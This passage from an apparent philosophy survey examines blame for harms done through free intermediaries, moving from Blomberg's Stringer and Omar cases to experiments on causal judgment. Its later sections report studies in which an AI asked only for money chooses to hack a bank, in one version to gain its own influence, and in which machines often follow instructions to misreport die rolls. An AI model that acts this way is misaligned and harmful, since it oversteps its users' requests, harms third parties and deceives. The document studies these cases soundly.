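Rejecting the model removes one argument that an instigator must be less to blame than a killer, but it does not prove that she is equally to blame. One can still feel that an intermediary reduces her responsibility, "as if the other person were like a resistor in an electrical circuit" (Bazargan-Forward 2016, *Accountability and Intervening Agency*). Kadish shared this feeling and admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious".

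The difference in responsibility between the two agents probably comes partly from the risk each creates. If leaving the keys in a bulldozer overnight creates a 10 per cent chance that someone will take it, and a joyrider has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking something, the employee who left the keys has created a 5 per cent risk of damage and the joyrider a 50 per cent risk. But the first agent's risk is not always smaller. Bazargan-Forward credits a referee with an example in which the first agent's act has a 95 per cent chance of setting off a competent wrongdoer, who would do the harm 95 times in 100, and a 5 per cent chance of setting off a bungler, who would do it 5 times in 100. If the bungler acts and happens to succeed, the first agent has still imposed a risk of over 90 per cent, and the bungler a risk of only 5 per cent.

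Bazargan-Forward finds a further difference in that a human intermediary can wrong the first agent. In one of his cases, an employee forgets his keys, and a vandal uses them to take the bulldozer for a ride and damages property. In another, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake, and a gale pushes the bulldozer into something. In both cases the employee was negligent and may have to pay for the damage. But the vandal, unlike the gale, has also wronged him, by using his mistake for an end he rejects and so making him accountable for a theft. On this account the vandal commits two wrongs and the employee one, so the vandal acts worse, though this doesn't make the employee's own wrong any smaller.

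This account does not help an instigator. The employee can complain only because he did not want the bulldozer stolen. If he had left the keys out hoping for a theft, the vandal would have done what he wanted. Blomberg suggests that in such a case any extra wrong may be one the instigator does to the vandal, by corrupting someone who would otherwise have been innocent.

### Agreements, proxies and directions

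Someone who rejects the fixed quantity may still think that a causal link is not enough to make one person answerable for another's act, and that some special relation is required. Christopher Kutz proposed in 2000 that intentional participation in a collective wrong is enough, so that every bomber pilot over Dresden is answerable for the whole firestorm. Atenasio objects that this would also make a baker a mass murderer if he supplied the pilots with bread in order to help destroy the city. He thinks Kutz has not explained why one person's intention should make her answerable for the acts of people she has never met.

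His own explanation is authorization, which he defines as expressing a willingness to have someone else act on one's behalf, in one's name or to further one's aims. Agreements change what people may do and what they answer for, just as consent can turn a trespasser into a guest. If Clytemnestra hires Aegisthus to kill her husband Agamemnon, both are to blame for the death, but she is not to blame if Aegisthus decides on it alone.

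Accomplices rarely say "I authorize you", so Atenasio adds tacit authorization. In his example, four people rob a bank, and one shoots a guard to frighten the tellers. If the murder was part of the plan and all four knew it, the driver and the safecracker authorized it by playing substantial parts, and all four are murderers. He also considers a husband who leaves money on a hitman's table, says it would be great if his wife died, and insists he is not asking for anything on his own behalf. Atenasio thinks the husband's conduct authorizes the killing and his disclaimer is too disingenuous to count.

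Garcia-Godinez uses "authorize" more strictly. Building on Kirk Ludwig's work on proxy agency, he holds that a person acts through a proxy when she transfers to him a power to do something she is entitled to do. When a company announces a policy through a spokesperson, the announcement consists of two events, the company's authorization and the spokesperson's speech. On Ludwig's account, both parties help make it the company's announcement, and the public must be able to recognise who holds which role. Nobody is entitled to commit murder, so nobody can transfer a power to do it. For Garcia-Godinez, a mafia boss who "authorizes" a killing is like a player in a board game who authorizes another to buy a country, because the permission has no force outside the game.

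Clytemnestra has therefore authorized Agamemnon's death on Atenasio's definition but not on Garcia-Godinez's. The two do not really contradict each other, because Atenasio uses "authorize" to mean signalling willingness and Garcia-Godinez uses it to mean conferring a power. But if proxy agency requires conferring a power, it cannot explain why she is to blame. It may not apply to Ann's courier either, because he provides a service by driving a van, whereas a solicitor who signs a lease for Ann exercises a power that was hers.

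In later work, Bazargan-Forward defends an authority-based account. As Garcia-Godinez describes it, promises, requests and commands can make one person the deliberator and another the executor, and the deliberator's wrongful purpose then attaches to what the executor does. Garcia-Godinez objects that this fits masters and servants but not proxies, who have their own reasons and are not mere instruments.

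Two other accounts rely on how the intermediary takes direction. According to Blomberg, Eric Wiland holds that a person can be responsible for another's action when the two act jointly and one is under the other's direction. Wiland assumes that people are responsible only for actions they perform themselves or genuinely perform together with others. Story describes a colleague who phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. She sends him to the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk, where he finds it. He takes over her intention and acts on it directly, without working out afresh whether each step is a good idea, so he functions almost as an extension of her agency.

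These accounts may differ when the intermediary goes beyond what the first agent asked for. Suppose a moneylender tells a collector to frighten a debtor, and the collector breaks the debtor's arm. On Atenasio's account, the moneylender is co-responsible only for what she authorized, which was the frightening and not the fracture. Wiland and Story would presumably agree, because the collector was no longer taking direction or acting on her intention when he broke the arm. Bazargan-Forward's account seems to allow a different answer if the collector broke the arm to frighten the debtor, since he then exceeded her instructions but still served her purpose.

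Garcia-Godinez holds that the moneylender had no power to pass on, but he also discusses a lawful version of the problem. If a spokesperson announces a company's policy in insulting words that the company never specified, the company may have authored the announcement but not the insult. The company must pay for any harm a proxy causes while acting within her power. If she exceeds that power, the act is hers and she must pay, though the company may also be liable if it supervised her badly.

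Most of these accounts assign the moneylender too little blame if the collector has already broken the arms of five other debtors. She would have had good reason to expect him to do it again, whatever her instructions said. Atenasio could call her complicit, and anyone could blame her for hiring such a man. But she deserves more blame than a moneylender who sends a gentle collector because of what she could foresee, since the agreement is the same in both cases.

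### Lone Killer and Testimony

Blomberg bases his argument on foresight and intention and does not appeal to a special relation. He compares two cases, Lone Killer and Testimony, with characters loosely taken from the television series *The Wire*. In both, Stringer wants a man called Mouzone dead and acts in order to kill him.

- In Lone Killer, Stringer tracks Mouzone down and aims a handgun at him. He knows that if he pulls the trigger, there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die. He fires, and Mouzone dies.
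- In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of Omar, a notorious robber (no relation to Nina's helper), who believes that the death was an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer knows what Omar is like and puts the probability that the truth will lead him to kill Mouzone at 0.8. He tells him. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone dead.

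The argument begins with what Stringer directly controls. Blomberg calls responsibility for this basic, and offers five conditions that are together sufficient for it:

1. The agent has direct control over what she does, so that she does it freely.
2. She is aware of what she is doing.
3. She is aware of its moral significance, or that it has none.
4. She can feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation.
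5. The desires and values that move her are her own, and nobody instilled them by bypassing her capacity to reason.

She is also blameworthy if, in addition, the act is wrong and manifests ill will, indifference or a lack of concern.

These conditions cover only decisions and bodily movements. In Lone Killer, Stringer has direct control over his finger but not over the bullet, which a passing bird might stop. To extend responsibility from the finger movement to the death, Blomberg adapts a principle from Carolina Sartorio. If an agent is responsible for an act, the act causes an outcome, and she intended and foresaw that it would or probably would cause the outcome in roughly the way it did, then she is responsible for the outcome and for bringing it about. Under a parallel principle for blame, if she is blameworthy for the act at least partly because she intended and foresaw the likely outcome,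 she is blameworthy for the outcome too.

The words "in roughly the way it did" exclude deviant causal chains. If an assassin misses and his shot happens to wake a second assassin, who then kills the victim, the first did not foresee a death by that route, so the principle does not make him responsible for it. The principle does make him responsible if he fired into the air in order to wake the second man.

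Both cases have the same structure. In Lone Killer Stringer is basically responsible for flexing his finger, and in Testimony for moving his tongue, lips and vocal cords. He did each freely, knowing what he was doing and why it mattered, and each caused the death in the way he intended and foresaw, with the same probability. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in Testimony, as he is in Lone Killer. By "fully" he means without excuse and in proportion to the badness Stringer intended and foresaw, not solely, since Omar is fully to blame too. Omar's freedom makes him responsible, as a handgun could not be, but it does not reduce Stringer's blame.

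The same reasoning determines how much of Omar's conduct counts against Stringer. If Omar kills brutally, the brutality counts against Stringer if Stringer intended and foresaw it, but not if he had no reason to expect it. If Stringer hoped for a brutal killing but Omar kills Mouzone painlessly in his sleep, the cruelty Stringer hoped for does not add to his blame for the killing. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a first agent who was only reckless about what the intermediary would do, as the moneylender was, is responsible for the wrong but less than fully to blame.

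Blomberg claims that Stringer is responsible for Omar's killing of Mouzone, but not that Stringer killed Mouzone. On this view, "I didn't do it!" is often but not always a valid excuse.

An opponent would do best to question whether Stringer was wrong to tell Omar the truth. Blomberg holds that the disclosure was blameworthy partly because Stringer intended and foresaw the death. But Omar arguably had a claim to know how his beloved died, and a detective who told him out of decency, foreseeing the same risk, might have done nothing wrong. If Stringer's disclosure was wrong and the detective's was not, the difference lies in their intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Blomberg allows that telling the truth may not be culpable "as such" but thinks Stringer can still be fully to blame for the killing. His conditions are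 only meant to be sufficient, so he could drop the requirement of wrongdoing, but he would then need another premise to show that the agent is to blame for the outcome.

### Whether the responsibility is second-class

Some philosophers would accept all this but say that Stringer's responsibility for Omar's act is of a lesser kind. On Davidson's view of action, Stringer's killing of Mouzone in Lone Killer is identical to the movement of Stringer's finger, so he is responsible for an action. In Testimony, the killing is the movement of Omar's finger, and Stringer is responsible only for the outcome that Omar killed someone. Goldman's view has a similar result, because a person's basic act generates their own non-basic acts but only causes another person's.

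Blomberg replies that this distinction has no moral weight and seems to have some only because it resembles a distinction that does. If Mouzone's bodyguard falls asleep and someone kills Mouzone, people might tell the bodyguard that the death is his fault. When people blame someone for an outcome in this way, they usually mean that he was negligent, and when they blame someone for an action, they usually mean that he intended the harm. In that everyday sense Stringer belongs with those who intend harm, though in the technical sense he is responsible for an outcome. If a critic grants that Stringer could be just as much to blame for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, Blomberg sees no substantive disagreement left.

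Alfred Mele has described some responsibility as "second-class", with the example of a drunk driver who kills pedestrians. The driver no longer has proper control when he hits them, and his responsibility for the deaths derives from the earlier decision to drink. Stringer's responsibility for the killing also derives from something he did earlier. But Blomberg argues that the driver's blame is lesser because he was reckless, not because it derives from an earlier act. If he had got drunk in order to lose control and run people over, nobody would think his responsibility for their deaths second-rate. (Mele has told Blomberg that he did not mean "second-class" to imply a lower degree of blame.)

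The drunk driver example makes this reply convincing about the degree of blame. But it does not remove the difference in authorship, since both of the driver's acts are his own, while Omar's act is not Stringer's.

### Authority and Deception

The criminal law distinguishes Testimony from Lone Killer because Omar's free and informed act breaks the chain of causation. Blomberg uses two more cases to test whether morality should do the same. In Authority, Stringer, the acting leader of a criminal organisation, orders his underling Roland to kill Mouzone, and Roland does. In Deception, Omar's beloved died in an accidental fall, but Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone was the murderer. Stringer again knows that there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does.

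Most people will blame Stringer for the killings in both cases. On the authorization accounts, he is responsible in Authority because his command and Roland's acceptance amount to an agreement. Blomberg thinks the command matters only because it enables Stringer to foresee what Roland will do. (He reads Atenasio as holding that nobody answers for another's act without authorization. In the paper itself, Atenasio presents authorization as one defensible ground and grants that there may be others.)

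Deception is the harder case for anyone who wants to excuse Stringer in Testimony, because it involves no agreement. Stringer's foresight may be the same whether he tells Omar a lie or the truth. The lie interferes with Omar's autonomy and perhaps reduces Omar's blame. But anyone who infers that this leaves more blame for Stringer is again treating blame as a fixed quantity.

A defender of the distinction can still say that the lie is itself a wrong, which Stringer commits in Deception but not in Testimony. This would make his conduct worse in Deception, since he wrongs Omar as well as Mouzone, but it would not show that he is less to blame for Mouzone's death in Testimony.

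Blomberg allows that the legal rule may be good policy even if its moral counterpart is false. Courts judge after the fact and from outside, and can rarely be sure what someone like Stringer foresaw. Threats, lies and orders are evidence of ill will and control, so it may be reasonable to convict someone who used them but not someone who merely told the truth.

This defence supports caution about evidence better than it supports a fixed rule. Suppose the police find a message in which Stringer writes that he will tell Omar tonight and that Mouzone will be dead by Friday. Stringer clearly foresaw the killing, but under the rule Omar's act would still break the chain. A better policy argument might start from the value of truthful speech. Journalists and relatives of victims often have to disclose facts that could provoke violence, and a law that held them responsible for what their hearers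 did would silence many of them. Even this argument does not obviously protect people who publish the identity of an activist or a convicted criminal intending that others attack that person, which is Blomberg's example of Testimony in ordinary life.

Blomberg also seems too confident that Stringer would escape the law in Testimony, wherever the case was set. The English Accessories and Abettors Act of 1861, quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), punishes as a principal anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an indictable offence. Stringer set out to have a man killed and supplied the fact that brought it about, so a prosecutor could at least argue that he procured the murder. Judge Tally was complicit through a telegram that the killers knew nothing about. If the prosecutor is right, Stringer would be convicted of the murder as an accomplice, despite the rule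 about free acts. Kaiserman wants to abolish accomplice liability, and Michael Moore has argued, on grounds similar to Blomberg's, that a separate category for accomplices is superfluous.

### If nobody answers for luck

The symmetry argument assumes resultant moral luck, the view that people can be to blame for results they do not fully control. Blomberg does not defend this assumption and addresses his argument to readers who already accept it. Those who reject it hold that a person is responsible only for what is under her direct control, such as a decision, an attempt or a movement. On their view, Stringer is not responsible for Omar's act, so the conclusion is false.

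But for the same reason, Stringer is not responsible for Mouzone's death in Lone Killer either. Both cases still involve an attempt to have Mouzone killed, with the same intention and the same 0.8 chance of success. Blomberg points out in a note that the cases could therefore still be symmetrical, with Stringer no less blameworthy for talking to Omar than for firing the gun. Rejecting moral luck removes responsibility for what others do without giving the free intermediary any special importance.

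Zimmerman defended an intermediate position in a later article, "Taking Luck Seriously". On his view, luck affects how many things a person is to blame for but not how much blame she deserves. If Omar hears the truth and goes to the police instead, Stringer is not to blame for a killing, but he deserves as much blame as he would have if Omar had gone through with it.

Blomberg himself thinks that luck affects both. So on his view Omar's choice does affect how much blame Stringer deserves. Stringer would deserve less if Omar had gone to the police, just as he would in Lone Killer if a bird had been in the path of the bullet.

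## From 2008: experiments on how people judge chains with a second agent

Blomberg's view that luck affects how much blame someone deserves seems to match what most people think. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but when they decide how much to blame or punish the agent, they also consider whether the agent caused the harm. On this pattern, people would judge telling Omar the truth about equally wrong whatever Omar did next, but would blame Stringer more if Mouzone died.

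Cushman also found that when someone tries to cause harm and fails, people blame him less if the harm happens anyway by independent means than if it doesn't happen at all. So a gunman who misses would be blamed less if a stranger happened to kill the victim a minute later. One explanation is that people treat blame as a fixed quantity, so blaming the stranger leaves less for the gunman. This may be part of why Bernstein's Assassin A seems guilty only of an attempt, although the death in that story was not independent of him, since his shot woke the other assassin.

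Such findings test Hart and Honoré's argument better than Blomberg's. Hart and Honoré make claims about ordinary speech, which psychologists can check. If a survey went against Blomberg, he could reply that most people are mistaken.

### Voluntary causes and foreseeable ones

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of human actions and physical events that ended in harm, such as a forest fire. The three returned to the question in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton 2010). They found that people prefer a voluntary action to a physical event when explaining an outcome, as Hart and Honoré would have expected.

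This supports only part of what Hart and Honoré claimed. Someone who picks the man with the petrol as the best explanation of a forest fire may still think the man with the cigarette was one of its causes. The two men in that story also act independently, as Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) point out in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*. The smoker does not bring about the other man's decision, so we can learn little from the story about a first agent who does.

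In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the main events in sequences that ended badly, separately for cause and blame. Participants rated intentional actions and actions with foreseeable results higher on both scales than unintentional actions and physical events. They also tended to rate later events as more causal than earlier ones.

The effect of foreseeability on ratings for cause is surprising, since what a person could foresee makes no difference to how a fire spreads. Some psychologists think that when people call an agent the cause of something, they mean roughly that the agent is responsible for it. If so, a causal rating mixes two claims about Ann's parcel, that she caused its arrival and that she is responsible for it. But people can sometimes separate the two. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) mention police marksmen whom the law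 treated as causes of a barrister's death but not as legally responsible for it, because they had fired in reasonable self-defence or defence of others.

### Robustness and the exam

Grinfeld, Lagnado, Usher, Woodward and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, tested whether people hold an agent more responsible for an outcome that depends robustly on what she did. In the first experiment, 102 people watched animations of a player throwing a dart. The closer the dart landed to the centre, the more dice a computer rolled, up to three, and the player won if the dice added up to at least six. Participants held the player more responsible for a win when the throw had earned more dice. But more dice also made a win more likely, so this experiment could not separate robustness from the chance of success.

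A later experiment used an exam to separate them. Job candidates must pass a test on either algorithms or cryptography, and do not know which while they are studying. A candidate who spends three days on both topics has a 50 per cent chance of passing whichever comes up. One who spends three days on a single topic has a 70 per cent chance if it comes up and a 30 per cent chance if it does not. If the two topics are equally likely, both candidates have the same overall chance of passing, but the choice of topic changes that chance only for the candidate who studied one.

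Twenty students in Tel Aviv rated, on a scale up to 100, how responsible successful candidates were for passing when the topic turned out to be cryptography. Candidates who had studied both topics got a mean of 69.8, and those who had studied only cryptography got 52.8. In a follow-up with 60 students, half rated how far the candidate's studying had *caused* the result, and the order was reversed: studying only cryptography got 76.4, and studying both topics got 63.6.

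Grinfeld and colleagues explain the reversal by suggesting that people who judge the strength of a cause use everything they know, including that cryptography came up, while people who judge responsibility put themselves in the position of the candidate, who did not know this.

If that is right, the experiment does not help Usher much against Blomberg, who thinks that foresight explains what others attribute to robustness. No candidate knew the topic in advance, so those with the robust plan could also best foresee their chances. To separate robustness from foresight, the experiment would need a candidate who found out the topic beforehand and studied nothing else. Her success would depend on a single condition, but she could be confident that it held, like Carla when she knows that the circumstance is 8. Blomberg would expect people to hold her as responsible for passing as the candidates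 with the robust plan, unless they thought she had cheated.

The researchers then added a second agent. Participants rated all the candidates again after learning that the computer had picked algorithms but the head of recruitment had switched the topic to cryptography. The candidates' responsibility ratings fell. This is not evidence that an intermediary's free choice reduces the first agent's responsibility, because the head of recruitment was not reacting to anything the candidates did and so was not an intermediary. The fall may also be an effect of order, since every participant saw this version second.

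### Instigators and executors

Cheung and colleagues knew of no earlier research on how people judge two agents who act together, one instigating the act and the other carrying it out. They adapted a story from an English murder case. In their story, Adam contacts Ben online, meets him, gives him specific instructions for attacking a woman, Veronica, and tells him to make it look like an accident. Ben attacks her and she dies. At the trial, Ben admits the attack but says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says the death was mainly Ben's doing.

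Ninety British participants rated both men from 0 to 100 and judged Ben, the executor, slightly more severely than Adam. The mean ratings for causal responsibility were 89.9 for Ben and 75.0 for Adam. For blame they were 91.0 and 83.4, and for punishment 87.7 and 79.9.

These ratings are also evidence against the idea that people divide a fixed quantity of blame. The two men's blame ratings add up to about 174, and if participants had thought that any blame for Ben had to come out of Adam's share, the total would have been nearer 100. (The researchers also had participants give ratings that had to add up to 100. When they combined these with the free ratings, rescaled to match, Ben got 58.4 for causal responsibility and Adam 41.6.)

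The second study, with 99 participants, added a later cause. In one version, Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg, but the injury later causes her to fall down a flight of stairs and die. Participants rated both men as less causally responsible and less deserving of punishment in this version, but all the means stayed above 75, and blame ratings did not fall significantly.

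The third study is the most relevant to intermediaries. Each of its 136 participants read one of four versions of a story in which Adam asks Ben either to kill Veronica or only to "rough up" Veronica, and Ben kills her, either intentionally or by accident. When Adam had asked for a killing, participants rated the two men's causal responsibility almost equally, at 88.9 for Adam and 91.8 for Ben. When he had asked only for a roughing up, the ratings were 80.3 for Adam and 95.4 for Ben. Ratings for blame and punishment followed the same pattern. Whether Ben meant to kill her had no significant effect on the difference between the two men's ratings.

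This is a problem for the view that the intermediary's choice is what matters to ordinary people. When Ben is told only to frighten and bruise Veronica, he makes a free decision that goes beyond anything Adam wanted if he chooses to kill her, but not if he hits her too hard by accident. People who reasoned as Hart and Honoré expected would excuse Adam much more readily when Ben decides to kill, but the participants seem to have looked mainly at what Adam had asked for. They were also harsher on Adam than Atenasio's authorization account would be, since he got 85.2 out of 100 for blame for the death even when he had asked only for a roughing up. However, every version ended in a death and most of the ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to detect.

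Cheung and colleagues conclude that less foreseeable, later causes weaken a causal chain without breaking it, and that this is "somewhat consistent" with the law. But the 1959 rule does not cover people acting in concert, so a court would apply the law of accomplices to Adam. It is also unclear what rating would count as a broken chain. A participant who rates Adam 75 may think he was fully a cause but a less prominent one than Ben, or only partly a cause. The researchers did not ask whether Adam killed Veronica, so the study cannot help answer Davidson's question of whether Jones killed Clifford.

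### An AI system that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies, with British and American participants, in which one of the two agents is an AI system. In the basic story, a user asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", without mentioning any crime. The AI considers various options and decides to hack into accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

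Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how foreseeable the result was to each. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI. The later studies varied how much the AI decided, swapped the two roles, added the AI's developer, and split the AI into two parts. The table gives the mean causal ratings.

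| Study | What happens | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 |
| 2 | User asks for money by hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| 2 | User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| 2 | User mentions his ambitions, AI chooses both goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| 3 | AI asks human for money by hacking | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| 3 | AI asks human for money, human chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 |
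| 4 | User asks for hacking, developer ignored test results | 85.7 | 54.3 |
| 4 | User asks for money, developer failed to test properly | 38.1 | 73.3 |
| 5 | User asks for hacking, AI split in two | 88.7 | 51.8 (model), 56.7 (agentic tool) |
| 5 | User asks for money, AI split in two | 25.0 | 68.7 (model), 78.4 (agentic tool) |

In Study 2, participants rated the user as the greater cause when he specified the hacking, and the AI as the greater cause when it chose hacking on its own. Blame ratings followed the same pattern. When the user asked for the hacking, his blame rating was 86.7 and the AI's was 47.4. When he asked only for money, his was 49.7 and the AI's was 73.7.

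So an AI that carries out a criminal instruction is in a different position from Ben, whom participants rated above his instigator. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought Ben could have refused, but saw the AI as a tool under the user's control. One story is about a killing and the other about theft, so they can't be compared directly, but the explanation is reasonable. It also fits a distinction from the debate about Peacocke's neurophysiologist, between an intermediary who only passes something on and one who decides whether it will happen.

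However, two things change between the first two versions in Study 2: the AI gets to choose the means, and the user is no longer a criminal. He is "malicious" in the version with the explicit instruction, while in the other he has an innocent wish and no idea what will follow. Anyone who thinks responsibility depends on intention and foresight, as Blomberg does, would expect the user's ratings to fall even if the AI's choice didn't matter. Testing the AI's choice separately would require a user who wants stolen money, knows the AI will steal if he asks vaguely, and asks vaguely for that reason. He would be in the same position as Stringer when he tells Omar the truth, but none of the five studies includes such a user.

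Participants may have rated the user lower when he asked only for money because they thought the outcome depended less on him, rather than because the AI's decision came between him and the losses. They put the likelihood of the losses without him at 41 out of 100 in that case, compared with about 24 when he asked for hacking. Apparently some of them thought that an AI capable of choosing a bank robbery on its own might have done so anyway.

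The ratings for the third version are harder to explain. In it, the user only tells the AI that he has political projects and wants to raise money for a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and robs the bank. This user still got 48.0 for cause and 49.4 for blame, almost the same as when he asked the AI for money. Few people would say on reflection that he is half to blame for telling an AI about his plans. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 34 and 35, so a mean near 50 may partly reflect disagreement between participants who rated him very high and those who rated him very low.

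The participant counts in the paper also do not add up. For Study 2, Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people but analysing groups of 54, 56 and 52, which total 162. For Study 3, they report recruiting 160 and keeping groups of 78 and 82, but the degrees of freedom in their within-group comparisons imply groups of 82 and 86, or 168 in all. The text under the results of Study 4 is a copy of the text for Study 5, and the statistical tests for Study 4 are in the appendix. Errors this size could hardly produce gaps of twenty or thirty points, but they are a reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

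### Swapping, adding and splitting agents

In Study 3 the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank, participants rated him as the greater cause, just as they had when he told the AI to do it. When the first agent asked only for money, they gave the higher rating to whichever agent chose to hack, but they rated a human who made that choice higher (92.7) than an AI (79.5).

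An AI that vaguely suggested making money got 27.4 when a human turned the suggestion into a crime, while a human who made the same request of an AI got 50.9. The gap looks like evidence that people regard a human's choice as a more complete break in the chain than an AI's, but the two situations also differ in other ways. People expect an AI to do what a user asks, but they don't expect a user to rob a bank because an AI told him to make money. The swapped story also requires participants to believe in an AI that wants to fund its own political campaign. Earlier findings about whether people blame machines more than humans are mixed. According to Carro and Lagnado, people tend to blame automated vehicles more than human drivers, but in a study set in agriculture they blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision.

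Study 4 adds the developer. In one version, the developer's tests show that the AI can identify banking systems and suggest ways of attacking them, but the developer releases it anyway to beat competitors. The user then asks the AI to hack. Participants rated the developer's causal role at 77.9, not significantly lower than the user's 85.7, and thought the developer was better able to foresee the losses. In the other version, the developer fails to test the system properly, and the user asks the AI only for money and goes grocery shopping while it works. The developer's causal rating was close to the AI's in this version, although the developer was much further removed from the theft.

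Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. They compare the user who asks for money in Study 4, rated 38.1, with his counterpart in Study 2, rated 50.9. But the Study 2 story includes a paragraph in which Brown explains his plans for a political campaign, and the Study 4 story omits it. In Study 1, which also omits that paragraph and has no developer, the user was rated 42.2. That is only about four points higher than in Study 4, though the user in Study 4 had also left the AI unsupervised, which one would expect to raise his rating.

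In Study 5, a language model interprets the user's request and plans the steps, and a separate agentic tool carries them out. This is closer to how developers build AI agents. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool as more causal than the model, much as they rated Ben above Adam. The user's own rating was 25.0, about half of what he got in Study 2, where the AI was a single system. No one had told participants to share out a fixed total, but Carro and Lagnado think they may have spread responsibility over more agents and so left less for the user. (The participants in Study 5 were nearly eight years older on average than those in Study 2, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.)

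Splitting the AI did not lower the rating of the user who asked for hacking. He got 88.7, slightly more than in Study 2, though his rating should have fallen if people divided responsibility among everyone involved. Extra agents in the chain seem to reduce a person's ratings only if he did not intend the crime. Participants' intuitions are therefore closer to Blomberg's view than to a rule about free intermediaries.

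Carro and Lagnado also take their results to count against the "responsibility gap", the worry that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous AI systems can no longer be responsible for what the systems do. This goes too far, because the worry is about whether users and developers would *deserve* blame, and the participants who were ready to blame them could have been doing so unfairly. The results are more useful for predicting what juries will do. Carro and Lagnado note that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, and a jury that reasons like their participants will probably be unsympathetic to a developer who blames the AI.

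### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do when they are the first agents themselves, whereas participants in the studies above judged other people. In their first study, 597 participants each observed ten rolls of a die in private. They were paid the number they reported for each roll, in US cents, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

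One group reported their own die rolls. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. Some had to write a rule for each number on the die, so they could cheat only by stating the lie explicitly, for example by telling the machine to report every two as a six. Others trained the machine on examples (supervised learning) or gave it only a general goal.

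Participants asked for more cheating when they could instruct the machine through examples or a general goal instead of telling it exactly what to do. According to a preprint of the same research, this was so whether participants chose to delegate or had to, which makes it less likely that the effect arose only because dishonest people were keener to delegate. The machines tended to comply. They were often more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to a statement by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

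Delegation through people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had money to share with a stranger could appoint someone else to decide how much to give. They tended to appoint agents who gave little, and donations fell. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegation to artificial agents led to more cooperative behaviour in a game where a group risks a loss unless its members together contribute enough.

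The die-roll experiment does not show that a person who cheats through a vague goal is less responsible than one who writes out the lie, or even that the participants believed this, since they may only have felt more comfortable. Under Blomberg's principle, a person is responsible for a machine's false reports if she set its goal because she foresaw that it would cheat to reach it. But the finding is relevant to what the law should be. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the user who asked vaguely for money about 31 points lower as a cause than the one who asked for hacking. Their vague user was innocent, but a real court would often be unable to tell. If courts treated vagueness as a sign of innocence, people who wanted a machine to break the law for them would have good reason to be vague.

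## 2023 to 2026: AI subagents between tool and independent agent

People now delegate tasks to AI subagents, systems that receive a goal from a person or another AI system and choose some or all of the steps themselves. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco typed a request, and overnight an AI system negotiated with a stranger on his behalf and agreed to a price. Nobody could list in advance every step such a system might take, whereas a participant in the die-roll experiment could have listed everything her machine might do, because it only reported numbers from one to six.

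### From a request to a result

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, contrasts two requests. If a user asks a language model to draft an email, she reads the draft and decides whether to send it. If she tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference, it may search several airlines, enter her payment details and complete the booking without hearing from her again. Programs that ran a language model in this way, such as Auto-GPT, appeared in 2023. They typically work as follows:

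1. The system receives the request, along with standing instructions from its developer and perhaps notes from earlier sessions.
2. A language model breaks the goal into smaller ones, such as finding the conference dates and comparing fares.
3. The model picks a tool, for instance a web search or a payment service, and writes out the command. Ordinary software runs the command and passes the result back to the model.
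4. The model reads the result and settles on the next step, which may mean changing the plan.
5. The cycle repeats until the model treats the job as finished, or until the software stops it or asks the user to approve something.

The user chooses the goal and usually the accounts and files that the system may use. The developer chooses the tools and when the system has to ask for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may need approval before it edits files or runs commands, for example. The system settles everything else, including what the request means, how to get around an obstacle, and whether a step is important enough to check with the user. Here, saying that the system "chooses" a step means only that the request left several steps open and the system took one of them.

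Some agents act without waiting for a request. OpenClaw, a personal agent that Yao describes, starts on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions and sends messages through its user's WhatsApp or Slack account. Its user may have done nothing since setting it up weeks earlier.

### The tests restated

Like Ann with her courier, a user has finished her own movements before the system begins. Bishop, Aguilar and Buckareff were concerned with cases in which it was doubtful whether a patient had moved her own arm, but nobody doubts that the user typed. If a subagent's work fails one of their tests, the result is therefore milder: it limits how far one can stretch the description of her typing, from "she typed a sentence" to "she booked a flight". With that change, the tests become:

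- For Bishop, whether the step that led to the outcome was still up to the user when the system took it. She must have been able to see it coming and to stop or change it. Reading about it the next day is not enough.
- For Aguilar, whether the outcome came about by a route that reliably lets her do things of that kind. What she can do may then include what she regularly gets done through the system.
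- For Buckareff, whether she started the process for her own reasons and then guided it, with the system serving her goal throughout.

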